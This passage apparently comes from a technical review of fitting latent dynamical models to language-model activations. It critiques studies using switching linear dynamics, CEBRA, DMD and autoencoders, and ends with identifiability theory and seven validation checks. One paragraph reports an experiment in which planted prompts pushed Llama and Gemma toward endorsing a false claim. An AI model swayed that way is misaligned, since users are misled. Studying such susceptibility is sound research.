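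Inputs that change at every step are another reason to fit a model. Fixed-point analysis holds the input constant. This is a reasonable simplification for the sentiment networks, where most words barely move the state, but not for RandomTarget, where the input changes continually in response to the network's output. A latent model with an input term can use the actual sequence of inputs. However, RandomTarget also shows that a poor model of the dynamics can look accurate when the inputs carry most of the structure. Comparing the latent model's predictions with those of a memoryless model given the same inputs would show how much the dynamics contribute.

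## Results on language models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a fit of fLDS, LFADS or any similar variational model with latent dynamics to a transformer's activations. The closest work is four studies that each use part of the approach. Two fit switching linear dynamics to activations at the ends of sentences, one fits a single linear map across layers, and one compresses activations nonlinearly without modelling how they change.

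No technical barrier explains the gap. The comparisons in *BRAID* included LFADS with a Gaussian loss on smoothed neural data, so existing software already accepts continuous values. The default prior on the inputs that LFADS infers might cause trouble, though. According to Andre and colleagues, it keeps those inputs smooth over time, whereas the tokens of a text change abruptly. Supplying the tokens as known inputs would avoid this problem.

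*Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest variational fit, but the fitted model has no dynamics. It is a VAE trained on hidden states from chains of thought to score the quality of the reasoning. The score uses only the last state of a finished chain, and a chain scores better when several decoders agree on the reconstruction. To follow the reasoning over time, the method uses the model's uncertainty about its answer, not the latent state. Lv and colleagues also found that fewer than 128 principal components, about 3% of the network's width, held most of the variance, so PCA would be a strong baseline for their VAE.

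### Switching between linear regimes

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the final-layer residual stream at the end of each sentence while eight open models answered benchmark questions. They collected about 9,800 chains of reasoning with about 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next, roughly four per chain. Forty principal components accounted for about half the variance.

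A single linear map from one sentence's activation to the next had an R² of 0.51. The errors it left fell into clusters, so Carson and Reisizadeh fitted a switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) with four regimes:

h(t+1) = h(t) + V(M_s Vᵀh(t) + b_s) + noise

The columns of V are the 40 principal components, and s is the current regime. Each regime has its own matrix M_s and offset b_s, and another matrix gives the probabilities of switching between regimes. This model had an R² of 0.68 on held-out chains. Carson and Reisizadeh then removed its parts one at a time.

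| Model | Regimes | Drift confined to 40 components | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | 1 | no | 0.51 |
| One regime | 1 | yes | 0.58 |
| Four regimes, full width | 4 | no | 0.60 |
| Four regimes, offsets only | 4 | yes | 0.35 |
| Full model | 4 | yes | 0.74 |

The full model scores 0.74 here instead of 0.68, and the paper does not explain the difference. The fairest test of switching compares the two projected models that differ only in the number of regimes, and R² rises from 0.58 to 0.74 between them. Because the projection is linear, all the nonlinearity is in the dynamics, so the experiment does not show whether a nonlinear readout could describe the same activations with fewer than 40 latent variables.

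The gain from switching is hard to interpret, partly because Carson and Reisizadeh dropped every step shorter than a threshold to remove minor variation. Whether a step is kept depends on the next state, which the model has to predict. Filtering can also create clusters. If steps along one direction follow a bell curve centred on zero, deleting the short ones leaves two humps with a gap between them, and a mixture model will find two regimes where there was one. The effect is weaker in many dimensions. Repeating the analysis on unfiltered steps would show whether filtering contributed to the gain.

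A second difficulty is how the model chooses a regime. In the main text, the regime probabilities depend only on the states so far, but the algorithm in the appendix computes them from the whole sequence. If the reported predictions used the probabilities from the appendix, each prediction depended partly on the state being predicted. This can inflate R². If every step were +1 or −1 at random, a forecast from past states would have an R² of zero, but a model with one regime for each direction would have an R² of 1 if it used the step itself to choose the regime. The benefit shrinks in higher dimensions. If the unpredictable part of each step were spread evenly over 40 dimensions, choosing among four offsets could capture only about 3.5% of it, though it could capture much more if a few directions dominated.

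Even a real gain in R² from a switching model would not prove that the network has separate regimes. The unit that stored one bit, h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)), follows a single smooth rule and never switches. When its starting values are spread evenly between −2 and 2, a single straight line explains 90% of the variance in the next state, and three line segments explain more than 99%. A switching model could therefore improve R² by almost 0.1 over a linear model on this unit.

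Carson and Reisizadeh also tested whether the fitted dynamics transfer to other tasks and models. An SLDS trained on activations from Llama-2-70B solving maths problems had an R² of 0.73 on that task, 0.65 on the same model answering general-knowledge questions, and 0.48 on Mistral-7B solving maths problems. The two models' activation vectors have different lengths and unrelated coordinates, and Carson and Reisizadeh do not explain how they matched them. A general tendency of activations to return toward their average would transfer between models regardless of the coordinates, so the score of 0.48 is weak evidence that the models share dynamics of reasoning.

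Another experiment used about 3,000 longer chains, of about 50 sentences each, in which planted prompts pushed Llama-2-70B or Gemma-7B toward a false claim. A three-regime SLDS had an R² of 0.72 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma. It also predicted whether the language model would end up endorsing the claim, with accuracies of 0.88 and 0.85. A GRU, which can learn nonlinear dynamics, had an R² of 0.48 and 0.46 according to the results table, although the text gives 0.57 to 0.58. The GRU's lower score could mean that switching suits these data, or that the SLDS chose its regimes using future data, which the GRU does not use.

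### A nonlinear encoder for reasoning models

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar switching model but replaced PCA with CEBRA, a contrastive encoder from neuroscience. It compared four base models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with versions fine-tuned for reasoning. The problems came from the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH-500, and from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. This study too recorded one activation per sentence, at a single layer.

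CEBRA learns from pairs. The encoder turns a sentence's activation into a vector z of length one, does the same for a neighbouring sentence from the same chain to get z⁺, and for distant sentences or other problems to get several vectors z⁻. Training minimises

loss = −log [exp(z·z⁺/τ) / (exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ))]

where τ sets how sharply the loss responds to similarity. With τ = 0.5 and a single z⁻, the loss is 0.69 if z is equally similar to both vectors. It falls to 0.18 if the product with the neighbour is 0.9 and the product with the other vector is 0.1.

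CEBRA has no readout, so nothing forces z to keep the information needed to reconstruct the activation. At the extreme, an encoder could give all the sentences of one problem the same vector. The next state would then be perfectly predictable, but only because the latent state never changed within a problem. An R² measured in CEBRA's coordinates is therefore not comparable with one measured in principal components. Harrasse and colleagues' main predictive test is safer because it compares a switching model with a single linear map in the same coordinates. The table gives the gain in R² from switching, both with the sentences in their real order and after shuffling them within each chain.

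| Model and dataset | Base, real | Reasoning, real | Base, shuffled | Reasoning, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.049 | −0.437 | −0.250 |
| Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 0.075 | 0.061 | −0.341 | −0.349 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 0.088 | 0.039 | −0.165 | −0.166 |
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 0.072 | 0.035 | −0.225 | −0.229 |
| Qwen-14B, MATH-500 | 0.068 | 0.064 | −0.217 | −0.220 |
| Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 0.116 | 0.042 | −0.047 | −0.233 |

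With the sentences in their real order, the gains range from 0.035 to 0.116, about what a smooth nonlinear rule such as the tanh unit could produce. Shuffling the sentences made every gain negative, so the switching model's gains depend on sentence order. This control also reduces the concern that the regimes were chosen using the next state, because a model that did this would probably have kept some advantage on shuffled data. The control cannot distinguish discrete regimes from smooth curvature in the dynamics, because shuffling destroys both.

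The base model gained more from switching than the reasoning model in all six pairs, with an average gain of 0.080 compared with 0.048. This is some evidence against the paper's main claim that fine-tuning for reasoning gives a model a richer set of regimes.

#### What differs between base and reasoning models

That claim rests mostly on the matrix of switching probabilities. Harrasse and colleagues measured the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between each row of the matrix and an equal chance of every regime. The distance was larger in the reasoning version of every model, which they describe as a more differentiated transition structure.

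A simpler explanation, that regimes tend to persist, accounts for nearly all of the distance. If a regime continues with probability p and otherwise switches to one of the other K − 1 regimes with equal probability, the distance is exactly p − 1/K. It could be larger if regimes also tended to follow one another in a particular order.

| Model | Chance of staying | Effective number of regimes | p − 1/K | Reported distance |
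|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, base | 0.70 | 4.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama-8B, reasoning | 0.82 | 4.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B, base | 0.78 | 2.60 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 0.79 | 5.30 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-14B, base | 0.78 | 3.00 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Qwen-14B, reasoning | 0.77 | 5.80 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 0.74 | 5.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 0.79 | 5.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

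The formula comes within 0.02 of the reported distance in all eight cases. The check is rough because these values are averages over datasets, but there is little sign of a preferred order. The reasoning models either use more regimes or stay in each one longer.

There is better evidence that reasoning models stay in each regime longer than base models do. Harrasse and colleagues fixed the number of regimes at five and kept only GSM8K problems that both the reasoning and base versions of Qwen-14B solved. The average regime still lasted 8.65 sentences in the reasoning version, compared with 2.86 in the base version. A model that spends more sentences on each part of an argument would produce the same result, so the difference may partly reflect writing style.

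The difference does not depend on CEBRA's particular training. Replacing the neighbouring sentences in the training pairs with random ones from the same chain did not remove it in any of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, though in one the chance of staying in the same regime was only 0.66 against 0.65. PCA, a linear method, also separated base from reasoning models when followed by a switching model. It predicted about as well as CEBRA in some settings, but split the chains into more, shorter regimes. Harrasse and colleagues prefer CEBRA for its longer regimes, but this assumes that long regimes are closer to the truth, and CEBRA's training on neighbouring sentences tends to lengthen them.

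#### A criterion that compares upper bounds

Harrasse and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to prefer CEBRA. They prove that a switching model's expected squared prediction error satisfies

error ≤ noise + (K − 1) e^(−B) M

where B measures how well separated the two most similar regimes are, and M is the largest squared gap between the predictions of two regimes. They then state that CEBRA (C) has a lower error than PCA (P) if and only if

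B_C − B_P > log(M_C / M_P)

This inequality compares only the second terms of two upper bounds, and the method with the lower bound can still have the higher error. For example, one method could have a bound of 10 and an error of 3, while the other has a bound of 6 and an error of 5. The inequality also omits the noise term, which can differ between the two sets of coordinates. It also depends on the units, since doubling every PCA coordinate multiplies M_P by four and leaves B_P unchanged, which makes the condition easier for CEBRA to meet even though the data are the same.

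Even taken at face value, the condition only partly favors CEBRA. It held in 20 of 40 cases (16 of 24 for reasoning models and 4 of 16 for base models), although according to a remark in the appendix it held in all of them.

### Interventions based on the regimes

Harrasse and colleagues first tested whether the regimes matter by randomly swapping their matrices. The fitted model's predictions became much worse, especially in later layers. But this test changes only the fitted model, not the language model. Swapping the slopes of three line segments fitted to the tanh unit would also make their predictions worse.

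In a second experiment, Harrasse and colleagues changed a base model's activations while it wrote its answer. Every 20 tokens, a program encoded the current activation, found the nearest regime of the corresponding reasoning model, and looked up the most likely next regime. It then pushed the activation toward the state that this next regime predicted. They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight of its attempts. With the pushes, it solved between 22% and 60% of these problems at least once in eight new attempts, depending on the model and dataset.

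The unsteered model's score of zero is misleading because it comes from the same attempts that Harrasse and colleagues used to select the problems. A problem with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 66% chance of eight failures in a row, but a 34% chance of at least one success in the next eight. If success rates were spread evenly between zero and one before selection, the unsteered model would solve 47% of the selected problems at least once in eight new attempts. Llama-8B's highest score with steering was 46%. Running the unsteered model again on the selected problems would show how much of the improvement is due to luck.

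Another concern is that the program rescales each push to a length that does not depend on how far the fitted dynamics predict the activation should move. Random pushes of the same length might also help, by making the eight attempts more varied. Without a comparison against random pushes, the experiment does not establish that the recovered dynamics caused the improvement.

The regimes may be more useful for choosing among a reasoning model's attempts. PrefixGuard starts four answers, stops each after a quarter of the allowed length and keeps the most promising one. Its score combines the encoder's estimate of reasoning quality with the likelihood of the regime sequence and a penalty for time spent in regimes that often precede wrong answers. It then finishes that answer, generates some new ones and picks the final answer by a fixed rule. On the same hard problems, PrefixGuard beat self-consistency,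 which samples several answers and takes the most common one, in 11 of 12 settings. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points.

PrefixGuard's gains over self-consistency show that the activations carry usable information about whether an answer is going wrong. They are weaker evidence for the switching model, because PrefixGuard learned from answers marked right or wrong and self-consistency uses no such labels. A linear classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison. Some of the results are also noisy. The largest gain, 12.5 points for Qwen-14B on SVAMP, comes from a set of 21 problems on which the baseline's score had a standard deviation of 21.7 points.

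### One linear map across layers

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, applied dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) with depth as the time axis. They ran 100 exam questions from each of 57 school and university subjects through the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B. They then fitted one matrix to all the steps between layers, confining it to 100 dimensions of the 2,048-dimensional residual stream.

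On five subjects, the matrix predicted the next layer's vector with an average error of 0.190, as a fraction of that vector's length. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.245, and kernel DMD, a nonlinear version, had an error of at least 0.64. Over all 57 subjects, the linear error averaged 0.184. Kayal and Dashti also report an R² of about 0.99 for most layers between the third and the thirty-third. They conclude that the map from layer to layer is nearly linear except near the two ends of the network.

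#### What an R² of 0.99 means here

Kayal and Dashti define R² as one minus the squared relative error, so 0.99 corresponds to an error of 10%. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and if that output is a tenth as long as the new total, predicting that the layer changes nothing gives an R² of 0.99. Their definition also omits the usual step of subtracting the average vector. If all the vectors share a constant part of length 10 and vary around it by a length of 1, predicting the constant alone gives an R² of 0.99 but captures none of the variation.

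Comparing the linear map's error with the size of the change between layers gives a better measure of fit. The map's error is 78% of the error from predicting no change, so it explains roughly 40% of the change, measured by squared length. This estimate uses average errors, but it suggests a much worse fit than 0.99 does. It is unclear how much structure a flexible model could find in the remaining 60%, because some of that error may come from using one matrix for 36 layers with different weights.

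Sharing one matrix across steps also affects the claim about the ends of the network. R² was −0.04 for the first step, 0.35 for the second, 0.48 for the third and 0.73 for the last, and these four steps contribute nearly half of the average error. Kayal and Dashti attribute the poor fit to nonlinearity. But a shared matrix fitted mainly to the middle layers would also fit the first layer poorly if that layer were linear but different from the rest. Fitting a separate matrix to each step would distinguish the two explanations.

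#### Why the kernel result settles little

Kernel DMD implicitly fits a linear map to a very large set of nonlinear features by comparing states through a similarity function. Kayal and Dashti used a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off with distance at a rate set by the bandwidth. They tried bandwidths from 0.1 to 2 times a standard default. When they did not rescale the data, the error rose from 0.64 at the smallest bandwidth to 11.83 at the largest.

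Many of these fits did worse than predicting a vector of zeros, which gives an error of 1. A Gaussian kernel with a wide bandwidth should behave almost like a linear model, so its error should have approached 0.190. The opposite trend suggests a numerical problem, such as too little regularisation. The best result came from the smallest bandwidth tested, so an even smaller one might have done better.

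Other nonlinear models would not share these weaknesses. For instance, a small neural network trained on the linear map's errors could predict zero when it could not improve on the linear map. The experiment also does not test the advantage of fLDS, a curved readout from a few latent variables. A nonlinear model with ten dimensions could predict as well as a linear map with 100, and the comparison with kernel DMD would not show this.

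*The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for the small model Pythia-160M. The study averages each vocabulary token's hidden states over a corpus, projects them onto 16 components and fits linear, quadratic and local models to each step between layers. Because each step has its own model, differences between layers can't explain the nonlinearity. Dropping the other 752 dimensions could still make linear dynamics look nonlinear, because an omitted component may be a nonlinear function of the ones that remain. Both studies can be right, since a linear map can account for most of a vector's length while the change it misses follows a nonlinear rule.

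#### Fingerprints of topics

Kayal and Dashti compared subjects using the fitted matrices. They took each subject's 50 strongest eigenvectors as its fingerprint and measured the angles between the subspaces these eigenvectors span. For 72% of the subjects, the nearest neighbour came from the same broad category, such as the humanities, compared with 24% expected by chance. Fingerprints from two halves of a subject's questions matched each other 97% of the time. Results were similar in six other Qwen and Llama models.

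The fingerprints may depend little on the dynamics. The score was still 72% with all 100 eigenvectors instead of 50. Those 100 span the whole space that the fitted matrix can reach, so the choice of eigenvectors no longer matters. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not try a static alternative, such as the main principal components of each subject's activations, which might do just as well.

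### Squeezing each layer into two numbers

Of the four, only Fernando and Guitchounts trained a nonlinear readout on a language model's activations. Their autoencoder compressed each 4,096-dimensional vector from Llama 3.1 8B to two numbers and reconstructed the full vector from them. They trained it on the 64 snapshots from a pass through the network as separate examples, with no rule connecting one to the next.

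The average path through the two-dimensional space curved at first, then straightened as its steps grew longer. The autoencoder explained little of the variance in the early layers and much more in the later ones. The PCA results were consistent with this, with variance spread over more components in the early layers than in the later ones. Fernando and Guitchounts did not report how the variance explained by two principal components compares with that explained by the autoencoder's two latent variables, so their results do not show whether the nonlinear compression was better than PCA.

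Even if the autoencoder clearly outperformed PCA, it might not have captured any difference between texts, because the average activation differs from layer to layer. A nonlinear readout can use one latent variable to track the layer and map each of its 64 values to that layer's average activation. PCA would need more dimensions if those averages lie along a curve. Subtracting each layer's average before fitting would prevent this problem, and would also be sensible before fitting fLDS along depth.

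Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each unit's activation against its rate of change from layer to layer. The paths made an average of 10.7 turns, compared with zero when the layers were shuffled. Any quantity that rises and falls traces loops in such a plot, so the turns show that the units' activations fluctuate with depth. A linear dynamical system would need a rotation between two latent variables to reproduce the turns, but the turns are not evidence that such a rotation exists.

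Fernando and Guitchounts moved the activation to different points in the plane of the first two principal components and let the remaining layers run. The activation's path came back fairly close to its original course after a move in the middle layers, but often did not after a move at the first layer or at layer 31, near the end. They describe the dynamics in the lower layers as attractor-like, although the recovery they report was best after moves at layers 7, 15 and 23. The test used a single prompt, and each move also set everything outside the plane to its average. A move at layer 31 leaves almost no layers in which to recover, so part of the contrast with the middle layers comes from the design of the test.

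### Comparing linear and nonlinear reduction

| Study | Reduction | Dynamics | Comparison made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carson and Reisizadeh | PCA, 40 dimensions | one or four linear regimes | dynamics only | R² 0.58 with one regime, 0.74 with four |
| Harrasse and colleagues | CEBRA or PCA | several linear regimes | CEBRA against PCA, each scored in its own coordinates | PCA sometimes predicts as well, with shorter regimes |
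| Kayal and Dashti | linear subspace, 100 dimensions | one matrix | matrix against Gaussian kernel | error 0.190 against 0.64, but the kernel fit looks faulty |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | autoencoder or PCA, 2 dimensions | none | no score at equal dimensions | undecided |

Only Harrasse and colleagues compared a nonlinear reduction with a linear one under the same kind of dynamics, and they could not score both on the same scale because CEBRA, the nonlinear method, has no readout. If every method's predictions were decoded back into activations, researchers could compare, in the same units, how much of the next activation each method predicts with, say, ten latent variables.

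The strongest sign of nonlinearity in these studies is in the dynamics, where models with several regimes predicted better than models with one. Shai and colleagues found a similar pattern in small transformers, whose belief states lay in a flat space but followed a nonlinear update. If larger language models work the same way, a model with a linear readout and switching or input-dependent dynamics would be better to try first than fLDS, which has a nonlinear readout and linear dynamics.

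## Telling recovered structure from invented structure

All four studies of language models recovered some structure, such as regimes or a curved path. A good fit alone doesn't show that the network has this structure, because another latent model with different dynamics may fit the same activations equally well. A model is identifiable if unlimited data from it would determine its latent state, up to a stated class of transformations.

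### What a good fit leaves open

An affine change of latent coordinates, which can stretch, shear, rotate and shift them, never alters the fit. If Sz replaces z for an invertible matrix S, the dynamics matrix A becomes SAS⁻¹ and the readout first multiplies by S⁻¹, so the predictions stay the same. A circle in one fit can therefore be an ellipse in another, and the angle between two latent variables has no meaning. The eigenvalues of A do not change, so rates of decay and rotation are the safest quantities to report.

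Without noise, even the eigenvalues are open. Replacing z with its cube changed the decay rate in the parabola example but not the fit, and other powers work as well. If z starts from a positive value and keeps 0.9 of it at each step, then

y = z^p follows y(t+1) = 0.9^p y(t)

for any positive p, so there is a valid coordinate for every decay rate between 0 and 1. All of these are Koopman coordinates, and nothing in the prediction loss of a Koopman autoencoder tells it which one the network uses.

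The product of two latent variables with multipliers of 0.9 and 0.8 also has a constant multiplier, 0.72. Fitted eigenvalues of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 may therefore describe one variable, its square and its cube instead of three separate variables. Powers of a rotating variable turn at whole-number multiples of its speed, as with the tripled frequency in the two-frequency network. A nonlinear regression of each latent variable on the others would expose this redundancy.

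If the data pass close to the resting point, requiring a smooth encoder and a smooth readout removes much of the freedom in choosing the latent coordinate. Near zero, any smooth coordinate with a nonzero slope is almost proportional to z, so it must also shrink by a factor of 0.9. The cube of z is an exception only because its slope at zero is zero, and recovering z from it requires a cube root, whose slope at zero is infinite. If no path comes near zero, a network can approximate the cube root without steep slopes, so requiring smoothness no longer rules out the cube.

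Gaussian noise also helps distinguish z from z². If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each step of z, the average next value of z² is 0.81z² + 0.01. This is still linear in z², so a loss that measures only squared errors wouldn't rule out z². But the size of the noise in z² depends on z, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 when z is 1 and 0.014 when z is 0. fLDS assumes noise of constant size, so with enough data it would select z over z².

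An injective readout prevents latent variables from moving without affecting the activations. The small updates in the readout of Versteeg and colleagues guarantee injectivity only if each update always changes by less than its input does. Researchers can measure injectivity without knowing the true latent state, by nudging the state in each direction and seeing how far the decoded activations move. A direction with almost no effect probably contains invented dynamics of the kind that large recurrent models produced on simulated spikes.

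### Which theorems apply

If a model has a nonlinear readout and ignores the order of the data in time, very different latent variables can fit the data equally well. For example, suppose two latent variables form a round Gaussian cloud, and each point is rotated about the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. This turns straight lines through the centre into spirals but leaves the distribution unchanged, so a readout that first undoes the rotation fits just as well. Using the time order helps distinguish the two versions because the rotation also distorts the dynamics. If the noise originally spread the next state into a round cloud, the rotated noise spreads it into a bent cloud whose shape depends on its location.

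Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues (2021) proved theorems that formalize this idea in *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA*. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them. In their version, each latent variable depends on its own past but not on the others, an injective readout mixes them, and noise is added to the result. One theorem shows that the noise can be removed even when its distribution is unknown. The noise-free activity must have tails that are not too heavy, sufficient dependence between two time points, and no Gaussian component in any direction. A second theorem shows that the mixing can be undone, but it excludes Gaussian latent processes. It recovers the latent variables only up to their order and a separate nonlinear rescaling of each one, so it cannot distinguish z from z³.

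The latent process in fLDS is Gaussian, so the second theorem does not cover it. Hälvä and colleagues have another theorem for this case, with a stronger conclusion and stricter conditions. It determines each latent variable up to order and scale, but only if the data are noise-free, there are as many observed variables as latent ones, and the latent variables are independent with different autocovariances. Independence rules out rotation, in which each of two variables feeds into the other, so the theorem gives an analyst looking for rings little support.

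*On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li, 2023) is a better match because it does not require independent latent variables. At each step, the latent state follows one of several regimes, which have Gaussian noise and can have nonlinear dynamics. Any two regimes must differ for some state, and their means and covariances must be analytic functions of the state, as linear maps and many smooth networks are. If the readout is continuous, injective and piecewise linear, the data determine the readout and the latent dynamics up to an affine change of latent coordinates and a renaming of the regimes. When the regimes are linear, the data therefore determine the eigenvalues of their dynamics matrices.

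Piecewise linearity rules out maps that swirl a round Gaussian cloud while leaving its distribution unchanged. A piecewise-linear map that preserves this distribution must be a rotation or a reflection on each piece, and neighbouring pieces must agree along their shared border. The map is therefore either the same everywhere or has a fold, which sends two states to the same point.

These conditions seem to allow a single regime with linear dynamics, which is the latent process of fLDS. The readout that Gao and colleagues used has tanh units, so it is not piecewise linear. A simple change would make it so: replacing the tanh units with leaky rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and shrink negative ones. The readout would then be injective if no layer were narrower than the one before it and every weight matrix had full rank.

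A harder problem is that the theorems assume a model of the stated kind generated the data. When a latent model is fitted to activations, its errors consist mostly of what it leaves out, such as the current word, and we have no reason to expect them to be Gaussian or constant in size. But the example relied on the shape of the errors to distinguish z from z². Identifiability then makes repeated fits more likely to agree, but the answer they agree on may still be wrong about the network.

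An identifiable model can still give a poor estimate from finite data. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues simulated three regimes in two latent dimensions and recovered the dynamics with an error of 0.031 or less when they observed between 2 and 100 variables. When the observations were small video frames with 3,072 values each, the error rose to 0.309, even though the reconstructed frames were almost perfect. They attribute this to the reconstruction term of the ELBO outweighing the dynamics. Exact activations make the same imbalance worse. In one test by Hälvä and colleagues, which used three latent variables and a three-layer readout, the estimated latent variables had an average correlation of only about 0.7 with the true ones. Several of the models they compared recovered the latent variables poorly but removed noise from the observations well.

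### The capacity objection

A flexible enough model can impose structure on data that have none. Given 1,000 different activations, an encoder can send the first to 0.3 degrees on a circle, the second to 0.6 degrees and so on, and a sufficiently winding readout can send each angle back to its activation. The reconstruction is exact, and a rotation of 0.3 degrees per step predicts every next state perfectly, even if the activations were shuffled beforehand.

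In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind for causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The test runs the network on two inputs and uses an invertible map to convert the hidden activation for each into new coordinates. It replaces some of the first input's coordinates with the second's, maps the result back and runs the rest of the network. The swap succeeds if the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

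If the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for the task passes this test on any network that solves the task, provided the theorem's mild conditions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and for each output, every layer must have some activation that produces it. The network also needs enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps. Since each input produces a distinct activation, the map can in effect identify the input from its activation and move that activation wherever the algorithm requires.

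The experiments are more troubling than the theorem because training found the maps they used. On a task that asks which of two named people receives something, swaps succeeded 100% of the time in language models with random weights. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's accuracy.

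fLDS is less exposed to this objection in one respect. Its training sees only activations, so nothing pushes it toward a particular algorithm. But a researcher who tries twenty settings and keeps the one whose ring looks like the days of the week has put the hypothesis back in by hand.

One reply is to limit the map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the usual reason for preferring linear maps, which is that later parts of a system can easily use information that a linear map can extract. It reported no known case, at the time, of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly. The character-counting curve that Gurnee and colleagues later found is not a clean counterexample, since most of it lies in a six-dimensional linear subspace. Allowing only linear maps would still miss the onion codes in small recurrent networks, and it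 would rule out fLDS. Milder limits, such as few latent variables, a narrow readout and a cap on how steeply the readout can change, suit fLDS better.

Testing on held-out data is a stronger defence, because a lookup table has no entry for a new input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed. The same map had generalised well to new sentences with familiar names, even in networks that could not do the task. The held-out data therefore have to differ from the training data in a relevant way.

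The remaining reply is to weigh accuracy against simplicity. As training went on, simpler maps sufficed, which suggests that the network was increasingly organising the information itself. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot formalise it, and researchers who train classifiers on activations never settled the same question. An analyst can plot prediction error against readout size for the trained network and for one with random weights. If the trained network needs a much smaller readout for the same error, the structure is unlikely to come from the readout alone.

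### Structure that PCA invents

Linear methods can also invent structure, and smooth sequences invite it. Suppose each of several thousand units follows its own random walk, adding an independent random number at every step. The units share no rule and no latent variable. Yet PCA of a single long run finds that component k follows a cosine with k half-cycles over the run, and holds a share of about

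6 / (π²k²)

of the variance. The first three shares are 61%, 15% and 7%. Together they pass the usual 80% threshold, so the walk seems to have a linear dimension of three.

A nonlinear model would make the illusion worse. If the score on the first component is c = cos θ, the score on the second is proportional to cos 2θ = 2c² − 1, so the two scores trace a parabola when plotted against each other. One latent variable with a curved readout would reproduce all three components, and the analyst might report a one-dimensional manifold when the variable is only the time since the start of the run.

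This mistake is easy to make with transformers because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If every layer added an unrelated random vector, the path through the layers would be a random walk. Testing on new runs would reveal the mistake, since three directions taken from one walk in 4,096 dimensions would capture only about 0.07% of the variance in another. The test can miss it if each layer adds the same vector for many prompts, which is another reason to subtract each layer's average first.

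Sequences that fluctuate smoothly around a fixed average produce phantom oscillations. If many independent units have the same autocorrelation, and it depends only on the time between two steps, their principal component scores are close to sine waves even when no unit oscillates. The slowest waves hold the most variance, and two of them plotted against each other can look like a loop. A researcher can find out how much of a loop comes from smoothness by running the same analysis on independent random sequences with the same autocorrelation.

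### Seven checks, in order

The checks that take the least compute come first, because failing one makes the later ones unnecessary. All the scores should measure errors in decoded activations on held-out data, so that a convenient choice of latent coordinates cannot improve a model's score.

1. Compare the model with a prediction of no change. On a random walk of 100 steps, predicting no change gives an R² of about 0.94, although the steps themselves are unpredictable. An R² of 0.95 from a latent model would then be worth very little. The worrying result is an error only slightly below the no-change error, as happened with the linear map across layers in Qwen.

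2. Fit PCA with linear dynamics, using the same number of latent variables and then more. If the linear model does as well at the same size, the curved readout has added nothing. If it catches up with one or two extra variables, the curve may be real but hardly worth thousands of parameters. Both models need the same preprocessing and the same inputs.

3. Shuffle the steps within each sequence and fit again. Reconstruction should hardly change, because it does not depend on order, but the ability to predict the next step should collapse. If it survives, the latent state probably identifies the prompt and then stays put. The switching models of Harrasse and colleagues passed this check. Shuffling also destroys smoothness, though, so smooth random sequences are a necessary second control. A similar ring or similar eigenvalues in those sequences would be a bad sign.

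4. Run the same texts through an untrained network with the same architecture. If the same structure appears, the text, the positions of the tokens or the architecture produced it, and training did not. Such structure may still be real. It just cannot be evidence of anything the network learned.

5. Repeat the fit from new random seeds. Sedler and colleagues used five starting points for each model, which is a sensible minimum. Regress each latent state linearly on the others and compare the eigenvalues. Equal scores with different eigenvalues mean that the data have not settled the dynamics. Hälvä and colleagues started from 20 seeds and kept the fit with the highest score. This is reasonable for estimation, but the spread among the other fits is the evidence an analyst needs. Agreement proves less than disagreement, because every fit shares the same assumptions.

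6. Test on new kinds of prompt. Holding out random sentences from one template is too easy, as the experiment with names showed. A model fitted to arithmetic problems might face word problems, and one fitted to English might face French. If the reconstruction stays good and the predictions fail, the surface may be general while the dynamics belong to the training texts.

7. Predict several steps ahead. Fit a second matrix directly to pairs of states that are two steps apart, then compare it with A². The two should agree if the latent state really summarises the past. Longer gaps are more revealing. For the variable that jumped every eight tokens, the fitted model predicts a two-step correlation of 0.77, close to the real 0.75, and its error becomes obvious only over longer gaps.

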